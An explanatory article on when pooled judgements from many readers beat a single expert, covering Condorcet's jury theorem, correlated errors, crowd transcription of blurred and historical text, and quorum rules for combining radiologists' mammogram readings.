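# Pooling human judgements on hard perceptual tasks: when a crowd beats a single expert

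## How several imperfect readers can outdo one good one

A blurred word in a scanned letter may look like "dear" to one person and "clear" to another, since a smudge that closes the gap between the *c* and the *l* makes them look like a *d*. Suppose five people look at the word separately, and three type "dear", one "clear" and one "clean". The most common answer, "dear", is a crowd label, which is an answer that combines several people's answers. It can be wrong, since the true answer is whatever the letter-writer wrote, which none of the five can check.

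People pool judgements when something is hard to see and a single answer is too unreliable to act on. Two radiologists may search the same mammogram for a faint shadow. Several volunteers may transcribe the same page of faded handwriting, and software firms pay strangers to say what is in a photograph, then train programs on the answers. A reader is anyone, trained or not, who looks at an item and gives an answer. An expert is a reader with professional training in the task, such as a radiologist or a fingerprint examiner. A crowd is a set of readers, novices or experts, whose answers to the same item are combined. Aggregation is any rule for turning those answers into one. The simplest rule, majority vote, takes the answer that more than half of the readers give. If no answer gets that many, a plurality vote takes the most common one.

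The pooled judgements of a dozen or two mediocre readers can match those of one good reader. But pooling can also fail to improve on a single mediocre reader, however many readers take part. The result depends mostly on whether the readers make the same mistakes.

### Better than whom?

The claim that a crowd beats an individual can mean four different things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

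The easiest baseline for a crowd's pooled label to beat is the mean of its members' individual scores. The crowd's best member is a harder baseline, and a slightly unfair one, because nobody knows who the best member is until the scores are in, and the top score in a large crowd is partly due to luck. For someone choosing between one professional and many novices, the relevant baseline is an outside expert. But experts' judgements can be pooled too, so a crowd of novices that beats one radiologist may still lose to a panel of three.

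In a simple example, three readers answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The majority is right if the good reader is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84, or 75.6%), or if the good reader is wrong and both of the others are right (0.1 × 0.36, or 3.6%). The majority is therefore right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the average reader and 90% for the best one.

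A crowd can sometimes beat its best member. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review of the psychology of group decisions, cites studies in which the majority judgement of independent dermatologists was more accurate than that of the best single dermatologist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) identifies unequal skill as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better, since each new member may be worse than the existing ones. Giving the better readers' votes more weight helps, if someone knows who those readers are.

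### Condorcet's formula

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 how often a majority should be right. His argument concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. *When the crowd gets it wrong* lists the assumptions: the readers are about equally competent, they are statistically independent, and a simple majority decides. If each of *n* readers is right with probability *p*, and *n* is odd so that there are no ties, the probability that the majority is right is

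$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* of the *n* readers are right. The factor $p^k$ is the chance that a particular *k* of them are right, $(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that all the others are wrong, and the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose those *k* readers. The sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority.

If each reader is right 65% of the time, then in a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.65³, about 0.275, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, about 0.444. The majority is therefore right about 72% of the time. That rises to 76% with five readers, 83% with nine and 89% with fifteen. It takes about 17 such readers to match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

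Matching a panel of experts takes more readers than matching a single expert. If three experts are each right about 90% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. It takes a majority vote of 39 independent readers, each right 65% of the time, to equal that.

The returns shrink because two extra readers can change the outcome only when the existing vote hangs on a single reader. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give the exact gain from adding two readers to *n*. With *m* standing for (*n* − 1)/2, it is

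$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

For the readers who are each right 65% of the time, going from three to five raises the majority's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and going from 15 to 17 raises it by 1.4. The last factor, 2*p* − 1, is positive when *p* is above one half, so every added pair helps and the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Every added pair hurts if *p* is below one half. For example, three readers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

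### Two crowds that average 70%

The formula assumes that readers make their errors independently. Two imaginary crowds show how much this matters. In both, every reader gets 70% of a long list of yes-or-no items right.

In the first crowd, 70% of people read each item correctly, and chance determines who gets it wrong. Under these conditions, Condorcet's formula gives a majority vote an accuracy of 90% with nine readers and 98% with 25, approaching 100% as more readers are added.

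In the second crowd, everybody is right on the same 70% of the items and wrong on the same 30%. The vote is always unanimous, and it is right on 70% of the items whatever the crowd's size. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, use this as their extreme case of what happens to Condorcet's theorem without independence, since a majority of voters who all vote alike is right exactly as often as one voter.

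The first crowd makes independent errors, meaning that a reader is no more likely to get an item wrong when another reader has got it wrong. The second makes shared errors, which voting cannot remove. Every reader in both crowds scores 70%, so individual scores do not distinguish the crowds, but agreement between readers does. Two readers from the first crowd give the same answer on 58% of the items (0.7² + 0.3²), while two from the second agree on all of them. An organiser who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore pick the second crowd, which gains nothing from a vote.

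Readers' errors can also overlap less than they would by chance. If three readers each miss a different third of the items, each scores 67%, but two of the three are right on every item, so the majority vote is perfect. This is hard to arrange in practice, and shared errors are a much more common problem.

Keeping readers apart stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't make their judgements independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still look at the same evidence, interpret it using the same language and concepts, and may work under the same bad conditions, such as noise or heat. With the blurred word, every reader sees the same smudge. If it hides the gap between *c* and *l*, it pushes them all towards "dear", and so does the fact that people often begin letters with that word.

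### What a very large crowd gets right

Condorcet's reasoning can allow for shared errors if it is applied to each item separately. For a given smudged word, some share of all potential readers would read it correctly, and readers drawn at random from that pool are independent of each other on that word. As more readers vote, the majority settles on the correct answer if that share is above one half and on the wrong one if it is below.

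So a very large crowd is right on exactly the items that most of its pool gets right. If the pool splits evenly on an item, the vote remains a coin toss. In the first 70% crowd, the pool's majority is right on every item, and in the second it is right on 70% of them.

When an item has many possible answers, a plurality vote among many readers is right as long as the correct answer is more popular than any single mistake, even if most readers are wrong. For example, if 40% of people correctly read a word as "dear", 25% read it as "clear", and the rest scatter over other words, the vote picks "dear".

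Real collections of items usually fall between these two cases, and adding readers can then make the vote less accurate. Suppose that 80% of people get three-quarters of the items right, and that the remaining quarter are traps that only 40% get right. Individuals again average 70%. A vote of nine readers scores 80%, but a vote of 101 scores about 75.5%, and the score approaches 75% as the crowd grows. A small crowd gets some of the traps right because it happens to include enough people who answer them correctly, which is less likely in a large crowd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger crowds are reliably better if items a given distance above the 50% line are always at least as common as items the same distance below it. This example fails that condition because a quarter of the items lie ten points below the line and none lie ten points above.

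Experiments on face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person, fit this pattern. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that pooling helped most on pairs that about 70% of individuals judged correctly. Very easy pairs left little room for improvement, and pairs near 50% were close to the point where pooling switches from helping to hurting. The pattern was less clear in one experiment, where readers' willingness to answer "same" shifted and pooling reduced accuracy on some non-matching pairs.

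Majority voting can fail even when readers are right more often than not overall, if they are usually wrong on one type of case. Imagine readers who each spot 40% of cancers and correctly clear 95% of healthy scans. On a test set that is half cancers, their average accuracy is 67.5%. A majority vote among many such readers clears every healthy scan but misses every cancer, so its accuracy is only 50%. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* analyses the general case, in which the group ends up always right in one state of the world and always wrong in the other. Since 40% of readers flag a cancer and only 5% flag a healthy scan, a lower threshold that calls a scan positive when a fifth of readers flag it would separate the two almost perfectly.

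### Averaging numbers

Some perceptual tasks require estimating a quantity, such as the width of a shadow in millimetres, and the natural way to pool these estimates is to average them. In the best-known case, *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox at a Plymouth cattle show and reported that the middle guess, 1,207 lb, was within 1% of the true weight of 1,198 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) went back to the worksheets and corrected the weight to 1,197 lb, which is exactly the mean of all the guesses. Bang and Frith write that the average beat the winning entry, but one competitor also guessed 1,197 lb, so the crowd tied with its best member.

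If the score is squared error, the average estimate is never worse than the average member on any item, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and averaging doesn't make errors in the same direction any worse. Voting lacks this guarantee, and a vote does worse than its average member on every item that only 40% of people get right.

How much averaging helps depends again on what the readers share. Let each reader's error have variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two readers' errors. The sum of *n* errors then contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

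$$s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

If readers' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the variance of their average falls towards zero as 1/*n*. If the correlation *r* is above zero, the variance never falls below *rs*², where *s* is the standard deviation of a single reader's errors. Suppose single readers misjudge the width of a shadow with a standard deviation of 5 mm. Averaging a hundred independent readers reduces this to 0.5 mm. If their errors correlate at 0.2, ten readers reduce it to 2.6 mm and a hundred to 2.3 mm. No number of correlated readers can get it below 2.2 mm, which five independent readers would achieve. In experiments with numerical estimates, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found very little further gain beyond about 20 people.

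The accuracy of a majority vote has no equally simple formula. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in majority accuracy, depending on how errors cluster in larger sets of voters. Correlation between pairs of readers is therefore a reason for caution about a vote, but a poor basis for predicting its accuracy.

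The variance formula also leaves out any error that all readers share on every item. If people on average judge shadows to be 3 mm too wide, the average of a million people's judgements will also be 3 mm too wide. The median has the same problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the median of independent, equally competent estimates approaches the truth as the number of people grows, provided each person has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. A strong shared bias breaks one of those conditions, and they call the assumptions of their theorem "very unrealistic".

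Shared training also limits how much averaging can reduce bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve similarly trained evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgements reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, though it cuts random noise to 0.29 of one person's. The panel's answers are therefore very consistent but nearly as biased as those of any one member.

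## Reading blurred text alone or in turn

Sixteen people can read the same blurred page alone, with the organiser combining their answers at the end, or in turn, with each starting from what the previous reader typed. Working alone stops readers from copying each other's mistakes, but working in turn lets later readers use earlier answers as context. For example, a smudge is easier to read as "whales" once somebody has worked out that the word before it is "Killer".

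Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, compared the two methods on text they had blurred themselves. They expected people to do better working in turn, much as a crossword is easier when others have filled in some answers.

### Twelve blurred passages

The researchers wrote twelve short passages, because readers could have found existing text online by searching for the few words they could make out. An image filter replaced each pixel with one picked at random from nearby, which left some words illegible on their own. The researchers knew every correct word because they had the original text.

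The researchers recruited readers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 5 cents per attempt. For each passage, sixteen people worked alone and sixteen others worked in turn. Everyone saw a text box under each blurred word, with instructions to fill in as many as possible and to put an asterisk before any doubtful guess. People working alone started with empty boxes, while those working in turn saw the most recent guess in each box and could keep, change or delete it.

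A program then chose each word by plurality vote across all sixteen transcripts, breaking ties at random. For the readers working in turn, the researchers could have used the last person's version instead, but Little (2011) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Programming with Human Computation*, that this made little difference.

Readers got 65% of the words right when working in turn and 62% when working alone. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would turn up 73% of the time (p = 0.73). But the experiment is too small to show that they are equally accurate. The paired test gave a *t* statistic of 0.4, which implies a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points on the gap, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of more than ten points for either method.

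Under both methods, accuracy rose as the number of readers grew to eight, but doubling that number to sixteen brought almost no further gain. Plurality votes among people working alone usually follow this pattern.

In the experiment, several novices' pooled transcripts were better than a single novice's. No expert took part, so the experiment does not show that a crowd can beat an expert. The researchers had hoped that the passages would be too hard for any single person to read, but a few people working alone read some of them almost perfectly.

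The 2010 paper also reported that working in turn was faster, averaging 130 seconds per attempt against 159 for working alone. Little's thesis corrects this, because a few very long working times distort an ordinary average. On a logarithmic scale, which suits such data better, the typical times were 96 seconds in turn and 107 alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

### A misreading that made sense

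The averages are similar, but the results differ greatly from passage to passage. Readers working in turn got all but one word right in a passage about killer whales, while the vote among people working alone began "There Have are beautiful dont". A word-by-word vote can produce a sentence that none of the readers wrote, because each winning word may come from a different person.

On another passage the result was the reverse. The original began "Please do not touch anything in this house" and warned that everything there was old, expensive and easy to break. By the eighth reader in the chain, the boxes held what read like an offer of help, with the phrases "Please do ask", "anything you need" and "Everything is going fine". The next eight readers filled some gaps and changed little else, and the final transcript had 30% of the words right. Yet several of the people working alone deciphered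 the whole passage almost perfectly, and the vote among them produced it without a mistake. The blurred text was readable, so it was the earlier guesses that held the chain back.

The misreading lasted because the guessed words supported one another. Once "ask" was in place, "you need" was a sensible guess for the words after "anything", and each new guess made "ask" look more likely. Someone who suspected that the fourth word was "touch" would also have had to reject several neighbouring words, and the sentence would have made less sense until all of them were fixed. Little and colleagues found that people seldom went back to make such corrections. One reader, working on a different passage, complained, "It's distracting with the words filled in".

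Whether an early error lasts depends heavily on how willing later readers are to change what they see. If the first transcript contains a wrong word and each of the fifteen later readers has a 20% chance of correcting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. If the word fits its surroundings so well that each reader has only a 2% chance of correcting it, that figure rises to 74%.

Voting on the transcripts afterwards doesn't help much, because the votes are no longer independent. If the third reader types "ask" and the remaining thirteen leave it there, "ask" gets fourteen votes, although only one person may have read the blurred word that way unprompted. Working in turn can therefore create a shared error even on a word that most people would have read correctly alone.

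### Right answers that lost the vote

Little and colleagues also checked how much the voting rule lowered the scores. They imagined a perfect chooser, which picks the right word whenever at least one of the sixteen readers has typed it. With this chooser, readers working alone would have scored 76% and readers working in turn 71%.

This means that when people worked alone, about 14% of the words had a right answer that lost, either to a more popular mistake or in a random tie-break. For the last word of "I think some TV shows are really entertaining", for example, "entertaining" tied with "advertising" and "Aeroplane", so the right answer had a one-in-three chance. The 2010 paper gives "advertising" as the winner, while the thesis gives "Aeroplane". When people worked in turn, only about 6% of the words had a right answer that lost, but nobody typed the right answer for 29% of the words,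 compared with 24% when people worked alone.

The five-point gap between 76% and 71% is no more reliable than the original three-point gap in the other direction (p = 0.64). Choosing perfectly also requires knowing the text, so it is possible only in an experiment. But the test shows that a better way of choosing among the guesses could have raised the score without more readers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, giving more weight to a guess if the same person also filled in the surrounding words, since that guess had to fit more of the sentence.

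Their other experiments showed a similar trade-off. When people invented names for fictitious companies, those who could see earlier suggestions got slightly higher average ratings from other workers (6.4 out of 10, against 6.2 for those working alone). But people working alone produced the top-rated name for four of the six companies. Seeing other people's work made the answers better on average but also more alike, and that similarity is a disadvantage if there is a good way to pick out the best one.

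### Several chains kept apart

Little and colleagues propose a mixed design that gives readers context without relying entirely on one early guess. Readers in several separate chains work on the same passage without seeing the other chains' work, and later readers continue from the best transcript. With sixteen readers, for example, four chains of three could be followed by four more people working on the best transcript.

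If one chain in five gets stuck on a bad reading, and chains get stuck independently, three chains will all get stuck less than 1% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because every chain starts from the same blurred text. Agreement between chains is also more informative than agreement within one chain, where the second person may have copied the first.

The researchers did not try the mixed design in this experiment, and it needs some way to tell which chain is best when nobody knows the true text. They could pay other people to judge. Little's thesis opens with a badly handwritten comment on an essay. A program deciphered it by hiring some workers to guess the words in turn and others to vote on the guesses. The workers got 90% of the words right, though they read "flowery" as "phoney" and "verbiage" as "writing". This example covers only one passage and includes no comparison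 with another method.

### Words read by strangers on the web

Real transcription projects usually have no original text to check against, so many rely on agreement between people working separately. Little used this method to transcribe the handwriting on 30 medical insurance forms. Each reader saw one box cropped from a form, and the program kept showing it to new people until two had typed exactly the same thing. The results looked very good to Little, but he could compare them only with his own reading of the handwriting. Readers had agreed on 1957 in one box and 1952 in another for the same person's year of birth, so one answer was certainly wrong. The mistake arose because a handwritten 2 looked like a 7.

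A much larger system worked in a similar way. A CAPTCHA is a test in which website visitors type distorted characters to prove they are human. In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) describe using these tests to transcribe old books and newspapers. Two optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn images of print into text, first read each scanned page. If they disagreed on a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system showed it to people. This happened with about a quarter of the words in a typical book.

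Each visitor saw one of these unknown words beside a control word. The control word was a gold item, which is an item with a known answer mixed into the work to check the reader. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system also recorded their answer for the unknown word.

Each person's answer counted as one vote and each OCR program's as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people who agreed with each other and with one program were therefore enough, and three people who agreed could overrule both programs. If people disagreed, the system asked more of them, and it discarded a word as unreadable once six people had asked for a different one. Two people were enough for 68% of the words and three for another 18%. Only 4% needed six or more, including the discarded words.

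The system needed so few readers partly because people found these words much easier to read than the blurred passages. Visitors passed 96% of the tests, although that figure comes from the control words, which were probably easier than average because earlier readers had already agreed on them. Two people were also unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, because a word can be misread in so many ways. And the system distorted the word differently for each visitor, so a distortion that misled one person would not necessarily mislead the next. Faded ink could still lead several people to the same mistake.

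To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. ReCAPTCHA made 216 errors in 24,080 words, an accuracy of 99.1%, while a standard OCR program alone reached 83.5%. The professionals' transcripts originally contained 189 errors, an accuracy of 99.2%. ReCAPTCHA therefore came very close to a pair of experts but did not beat them, and the study gives no score for one expert working alone.

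reCAPTCHA's accuracy depended on software as well as human readers, so even this was not a pure comparison between a crowd and experts. Human readers never saw most of the words, because the two programs had agreed on them, and the researchers also corrected some predictable typing mistakes automatically. Many of the remaining errors arose when the software divided the page into words wrongly or missed words altogether, and extra readers could not have fixed words they were never shown. The scoring may also have been slightly generous, because the researchers rechecked the professionals' text only where reCAPTCHA's differed from it, so any mistake that appeared in both would have counted as correct.

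The professionals could see whole sentences, while website visitors saw each unknown word out of context. The missing context mattered less than it would have with the blurred passages, because most of the old print was legible one word at a time. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest that having several people type each word protected the system against typing errors. The visitors also worked separately, so nobody had to wait for anybody else. In its first year, the system transcribed 440 million words through more than 40,000 websites.

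Separate reading is harder to sustain when volunteers also have to settle the disagreements. FamilySearch, a genealogical organisation, used to have two people copy each historical record independently and a third settle any differences. According to FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* (2013), nearly four million images were then waiting for that third person. FamilySearch has since moved to a form of working in turn, and its *Get Involved* page describes volunteers checking transcriptions made by software.

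### Letters about slavery

Handwritten letters are more like the blurred passages than single printed words are, because the sense of a line often helps with a difficult word. Volunteers on the research website Zooniverse had traditionally transcribed documents without seeing each other's work. In *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues (2019) tested whether volunteers should work this way, using letters by American anti-slavery campaigners from the Boston Public Library's collection.

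From January to September 2018, volunteers used one of two versions of the site. In both, they marked a line of handwriting and transcribed it. In the individual version, they could not see anyone else's transcriptions. In the collaborative version, they could click a line that someone had already marked to open a menu of earlier transcriptions, then accept one, edit one or type their own.

A program lined up the different versions of each line word by word and took the most common word at each position. It treated a line as finished when, on average, three volunteers agreed on each word. This agreement was weaker evidence in the collaborative version, where accepting someone else's text counted as agreeing with it, so one person's reading and two acceptances could finish a line.

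The researchers picked five letters at random, 19 pages in all, and had an expert from the Massachusetts Historical Society transcribe them. They scored the collaborative and individual versions by character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the expert's text. The collaborative version was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the individual version was closer on four, and they tied on one. On those four pages the error rates were fairly close, with the largest gap between 3.9% and 5.3%.

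The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the test was one-sided, meaning it counted only chance results in favour of the collaborative version. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04. The 19 pages also come from only five letters, so they are not 19 independent tests.

Three pages had much larger gaps than the rest, partly for reasons other than misreading. On one, a technical fault left the individual version with no transcription. The other two were from a letter written around the margins of a printed circular. The program merged closely spaced lines into nonsense, and many people working alone skipped the cramped handwriting towards the bottom of those pages. When the researchers left out all three pages, the average gap shrank, but the gaps became more consistent and the evidence for the collaborative version got stronger (p = 0.0036,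 or about 0.007 two-sided).

The site also did not assign volunteers fully at random. It split logged-in volunteers between the two versions but sent everyone else to the individual one. If those who had not logged in were less careful, this would have made working alone look worse than it was.

The collaborative version had a clearer advantage in speed. About 1,500 logged-in volunteers worked on each version, submitting 245,000 lines in the collaborative one and 187,000 in the individual one. By late October 2018 the collaborative group had finished its set of letters, while the individual group was less than halfway through an identical set. Blickhan and colleagues then closed the individual version.

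Working in turn was also slightly ahead in the 2010 experiment, though that lead could easily have been chance. Readers in both studies tended to leave earlier work alone. When the Zooniverse volunteers opened the menu of earlier transcriptions, they accepted one without editing it about 80% of the time. Blickhan and colleagues infer from this that the earlier transcriptions were good, and the low error rates support that conclusion. The acceptance rate alone would not support it, since the readers who kept "Please do ask" were also accepting earlier work.

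Zooniverse's sample contains no collapse like that one. The letters were far more legible than the blurred passages, so the first reading of a line was usually close to right and copying it did little harm. The menu may also have helped, because volunteers had to click to see earlier versions and it showed several when they existed. The 2010 experiment instead put a single guess in every box before the reader had looked at the word. Little and colleagues had suggested showing more than one guess, or hiding some at random.

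An expert took part this time, but only to provide the reference label, which the researchers used to score everyone else's answers. If a volunteer correctly read a word that the expert had misread, the researchers counted the volunteer's answer as an error. The study can therefore show which group came closer to the expert, but not whether a crowd can do better than an expert.

### Choosing between the designs

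Seeing earlier answers does not necessarily make people less accurate. In *Sequential collaboration* (Mayer and Heck, 2022), groups of four to six people took turns answering general-knowledge questions or locating cities on a map, and each person could keep or change the previous answer. The answers improved along the chain, and the final ones were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers. But those tasks allow small corrections, such as moving a city slightly east, whereas a reader of blurred text who thinks "ask" should be "touch" may have to replace the whole phrase.

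Readers should usually work alone when each item can be read by itself and most people can read it, as with reCAPTCHA's printed words. Two or three matching answers are then enough to settle most items. Working in turn suits longer texts in which one word helps with the next, provided that first readings are usually right or later readers correct the wrong ones. If the text is so degraded that a plausible misreading is likely, it is safer to run at least two or three separate chains of readers, with no chain shown another's answers, and to count each chain as one vote however many people worked on it.

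An organiser who is unsure which case applies can run a test using a few passages whose text is already known. One group of readers gets the passages with empty boxes, and another gets them with plausible wrong words filled in. If the second group corrects nearly all the wrong words in places where the first group can read the text, a single chain is probably safe. If the second group leaves many of those wrong words in place, readers should start alone or in separate chains.

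## Pooling several trained readers

In the transcription studies, experts mostly supplied the reference text used to score everyone else. In medical imaging the readers are experts, so researchers can test whether a group of them does better than its best member.

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The true-positive rate is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and the false-positive rate is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist recalls. A single reader can usually improve one rate only by making the other worse. For example, a radiologist who starts recalling women over fainter shadows will find more cancers but also recall more women without cancer.

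### 101 radiologists and 182 mammograms

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested whether a group can improve both rates at once. They used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, who had each worked alone. The average mammogram had 92 readings. Follow-up records showed which women had cancer, so the correct answers did not depend on other radiologists' opinions.

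The groups in this study were simulated. A computer drew up to fifteen radiologists at random, combined the answers they had already given, and compared the result with the truth. It did this 2,500 times for each group size and each rule for combining answers.

Single radiologists had average true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.762 and 0.336. Groups of five could raise the true-positive rate to 0.861 while recalling about as many healthy women as a single reader, or cut the false-positive rate to 0.226 while finding about as many cancers. Among 100 women with cancer and 100 without, that means either ten more cancers found or eleven fewer healthy women recalled. The gains levelled off at about nine readers.

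On average, the groups also beat their best member on both rates. Beating the best member is harder for a larger group, because it is more likely to include an outstanding reader.

### Where to put the threshold

Wolf and colleagues got these results with a quorum rule, which recalls a woman if the share of readers who flag her scan reaches a set threshold. A majority vote is a quorum rule with the threshold at one half.

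If radiologists had the average rates, about 76% would flag a scan with cancer and about 34% would flag a healthy one. The threshold for recall belongs between these figures, as with the imaginary readers who spotted only 40% of cancers. If a very large group of independent readers used a threshold below 34%, they would recall nearly everybody, and with one above 76% they would recall almost nobody.

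In a small group, the share of flags varies by chance, so the exact threshold matters more. The table gives results for five readers who have the study's average rates and err independently.

| Flags needed to recall a woman | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Single reader | 76% | 34% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.9% | 87% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 54% |
| 3 of 5 | 91% | 21% |
| 4 of 5 | 66% | 5% |
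| 5 of 5 | 26% | 0.4% |

Each step down the table recalls fewer healthy women but misses more cancers. Only a threshold of three flags beats the single reader on both counts. A threshold of two flags out of five, or 40%, lies between the two rates, but it still recalls more than half of the healthy women because two out of five readers will often flag the same healthy scan by chance. With several hundred independent readers, 40% of them would almost never flag the same healthy scan.

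The real groups of five radiologists did less well than the table's figures for independent readers, evidently because some mammograms misled many radiologists at once. Five independent readers would find 91% of cancers and recall only 21% of healthy women under the same rule. The real groups either found 86% of cancers with no reduction in false alarms, or cut false alarms to 23% without finding more cancers.

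Choosing a threshold requires estimating the readers' two rates. Wolf and colleagues did this on a random half of the mammograms, set the threshold halfway between the rates, and tested it on the other half. With the average rates, the halfway point is 0.549, so a group of fifteen needs nine flags, whereas a majority needs eight. The quorum groups therefore raised fewer false alarms than the majority-vote groups but found slightly fewer cancers. Their overall accuracy was higher, and it rose slightly further when the researchers gave more weight to the votes of more accurate readers.

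The best threshold also depends on how cautious the readers already are. According to *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, a threshold below one half generally suits a condition that is rare, or one for which false alarms are harmful. Both are reasons to avoid raising an alarm, so sensible readers will already flag a case only when they are fairly sure. Fewer than half of them may then flag a true case, and a majority vote would miss it.

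### When the best member beats the group

Wolf and colleagues' comparison with the best member is an average over random groups, so it does not show that every group beats its best member. Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led a follow-up study in 2016 to find out which groups do. It covered more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, including the same radiologists and dermatologists looking for skin cancer. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the best member did better alone. This held for groups of different sizes, and whether the best member was excellent or only fairly good.

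Two groups of three readers show why. For simplicity, suppose that each reader is equally accurate on scans with and without disease, and that all errors are independent.

In one group, the three readers are right 85%, 80% and 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 91.2% of the time (0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.64), about six points above the best reader, using the same calculation as for the earlier trio (90%, 60% and 60%).

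In the other group, the readers are right 95%, 75% and 75% of the time, which gives the same average. The majority is right 91.9% of the time, slightly more often than in the first group but three points less often than the best reader alone.

A vote among three readers differs from the best reader's answer only when both of the others disagree with it. The vote is more accurate than the best reader if the other two are more likely to be right in those cases. When the readers' errors are independent, this happens if the other two readers' odds, multiplied together, exceed the best reader's odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time have odds of 4 each, which multiply to 16, so voting with them improves on any third reader who is right less than about 94% of the time. If they are each right 75% of the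 time, their odds are 3 each and the product is 9, so voting with them is worse than relying on a third reader who is right more than 90% of the time.

Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, measured when pooled readings beat a single expert's on images of the lower spine. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists each read the same 300 X-rays, looking for serious problems such as fractures, infections and tumours. Another fourteen read magnetic resonance (MR) images, with four or five people reading each set of 100. The researchers scored each reader by Youden's index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect reader scores 1, and someone who guesses scores 0.

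Majority votes nearly always beat the group's average member. On the X-rays, the researchers drew 250 groups at each of four sizes, from three readers to nine, and every group had a higher Youden's index than its members' average. The largest gain came from going from one reader to three. In the smaller groups, though, most of the reliable improvement was in correctly identifying normal X-rays. The gain in finding abnormal ones was statistically significant only with seven or nine readers.

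To compare the majority vote with the best member, the researchers formed every possible group of three readers. They used 70% of the images to identify each group's best reader and measure how much the three differed, then compared that reader with the majority vote on the remaining 30%. This is fairer to the group than choosing the best reader from all the scores, because luck on the first set of images does not carry over to the second.

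The majority tended to win when the average gap between two members' scores on Youden's index was below 0.17, and the best reader tended to win above that. The average gaps in the imaginary groups are 0.07 and 0.27. With two readers who are right 80% of the time, the odds rule gives a threshold of 0.19, close to the researchers' finding.

The figure of 0.17 is only a rough guide. It comes from 27 readers, and the groups overlapped heavily because each reader belonged to many of them. The reference labels for the MR images were other experts' opinions, and those experts may have made some of the same mistakes as the readers. Groups with a wide range of skill also did worse than the best reader for different reasons on the two kinds of image, mainly because they flagged more normal X-rays but missed more abnormal MR images.

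### Choosing between the group and one reader

If nobody knows how accurate each reader is, pooling their answers is better than picking one reader more or less at random. A random pick gives average accuracy, and a group of competent readers usually beats that. If good records show that one reader is far more accurate than the rest, it is better to use that reader alone or to pool their answers with those of others who are nearly as good.

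The records need to cover enough cases to separate skill from luck. Two readers who both find 80% of abnormalities could easily score 74% and 86% on a set with 50 abnormal images. Anyone who dropped the lower scorer would lose a reader whose answers were just as useful.

Seniority is a poor substitute for records of readers' past accuracy. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of three to nine British general practitioners using two datasets, one of 260 doctors diagnosing written cases and one of 30 doctors diagnosing patients played by actors. In both, the group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average doctor's. Using the diagnosis of the doctor with the most years in practice generally lowered accuracy. Using the most confident doctor's diagnosis improved accuracy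 slightly on the written cases but not with the actors.

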